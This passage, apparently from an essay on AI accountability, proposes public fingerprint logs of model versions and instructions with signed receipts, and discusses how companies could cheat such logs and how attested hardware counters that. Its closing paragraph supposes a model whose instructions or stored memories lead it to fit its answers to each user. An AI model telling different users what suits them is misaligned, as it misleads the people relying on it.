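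An AI company could log a fingerprint of every model version and every set of instructions on the day it starts using them, without revealing the instructions. If a court or an auditor later demanded the instructions, the fingerprint would prove whether the company had handed over the real text. Each answer could carry a signed receipt that identifies the log entry in force at the time.

This would have helped a lot to explain the jump of 3 September 2024. New entries for that date in both companies' logs would have suggested that the companies caused it. If neither log had changed, Cen and colleagues could have started by checking their own software.

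A dishonest company could still log one model and run another. Preventing that takes special hardware that reports which software it has loaded. Apple does something like this for AI requests it processes on its servers. It logs the server software publicly, and an iPhone sends data only to a machine that can prove it is running a logged version. A company could also keep two logs and show one to farmers and the other to investors. The usual defence is for independent observers to compare the final fingerprints they received, which is much easier than comparing speeches.

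None of this could prove that the answers are consistent. A farmer and an investor might hold valid receipts for the same model, with the same instructions, on the same day, and still have opposite answers about the subsidy, because they asked different questions and the model had different stored memories about them. The log might also accurately record instructions that tell the model to fit its answers to the user.
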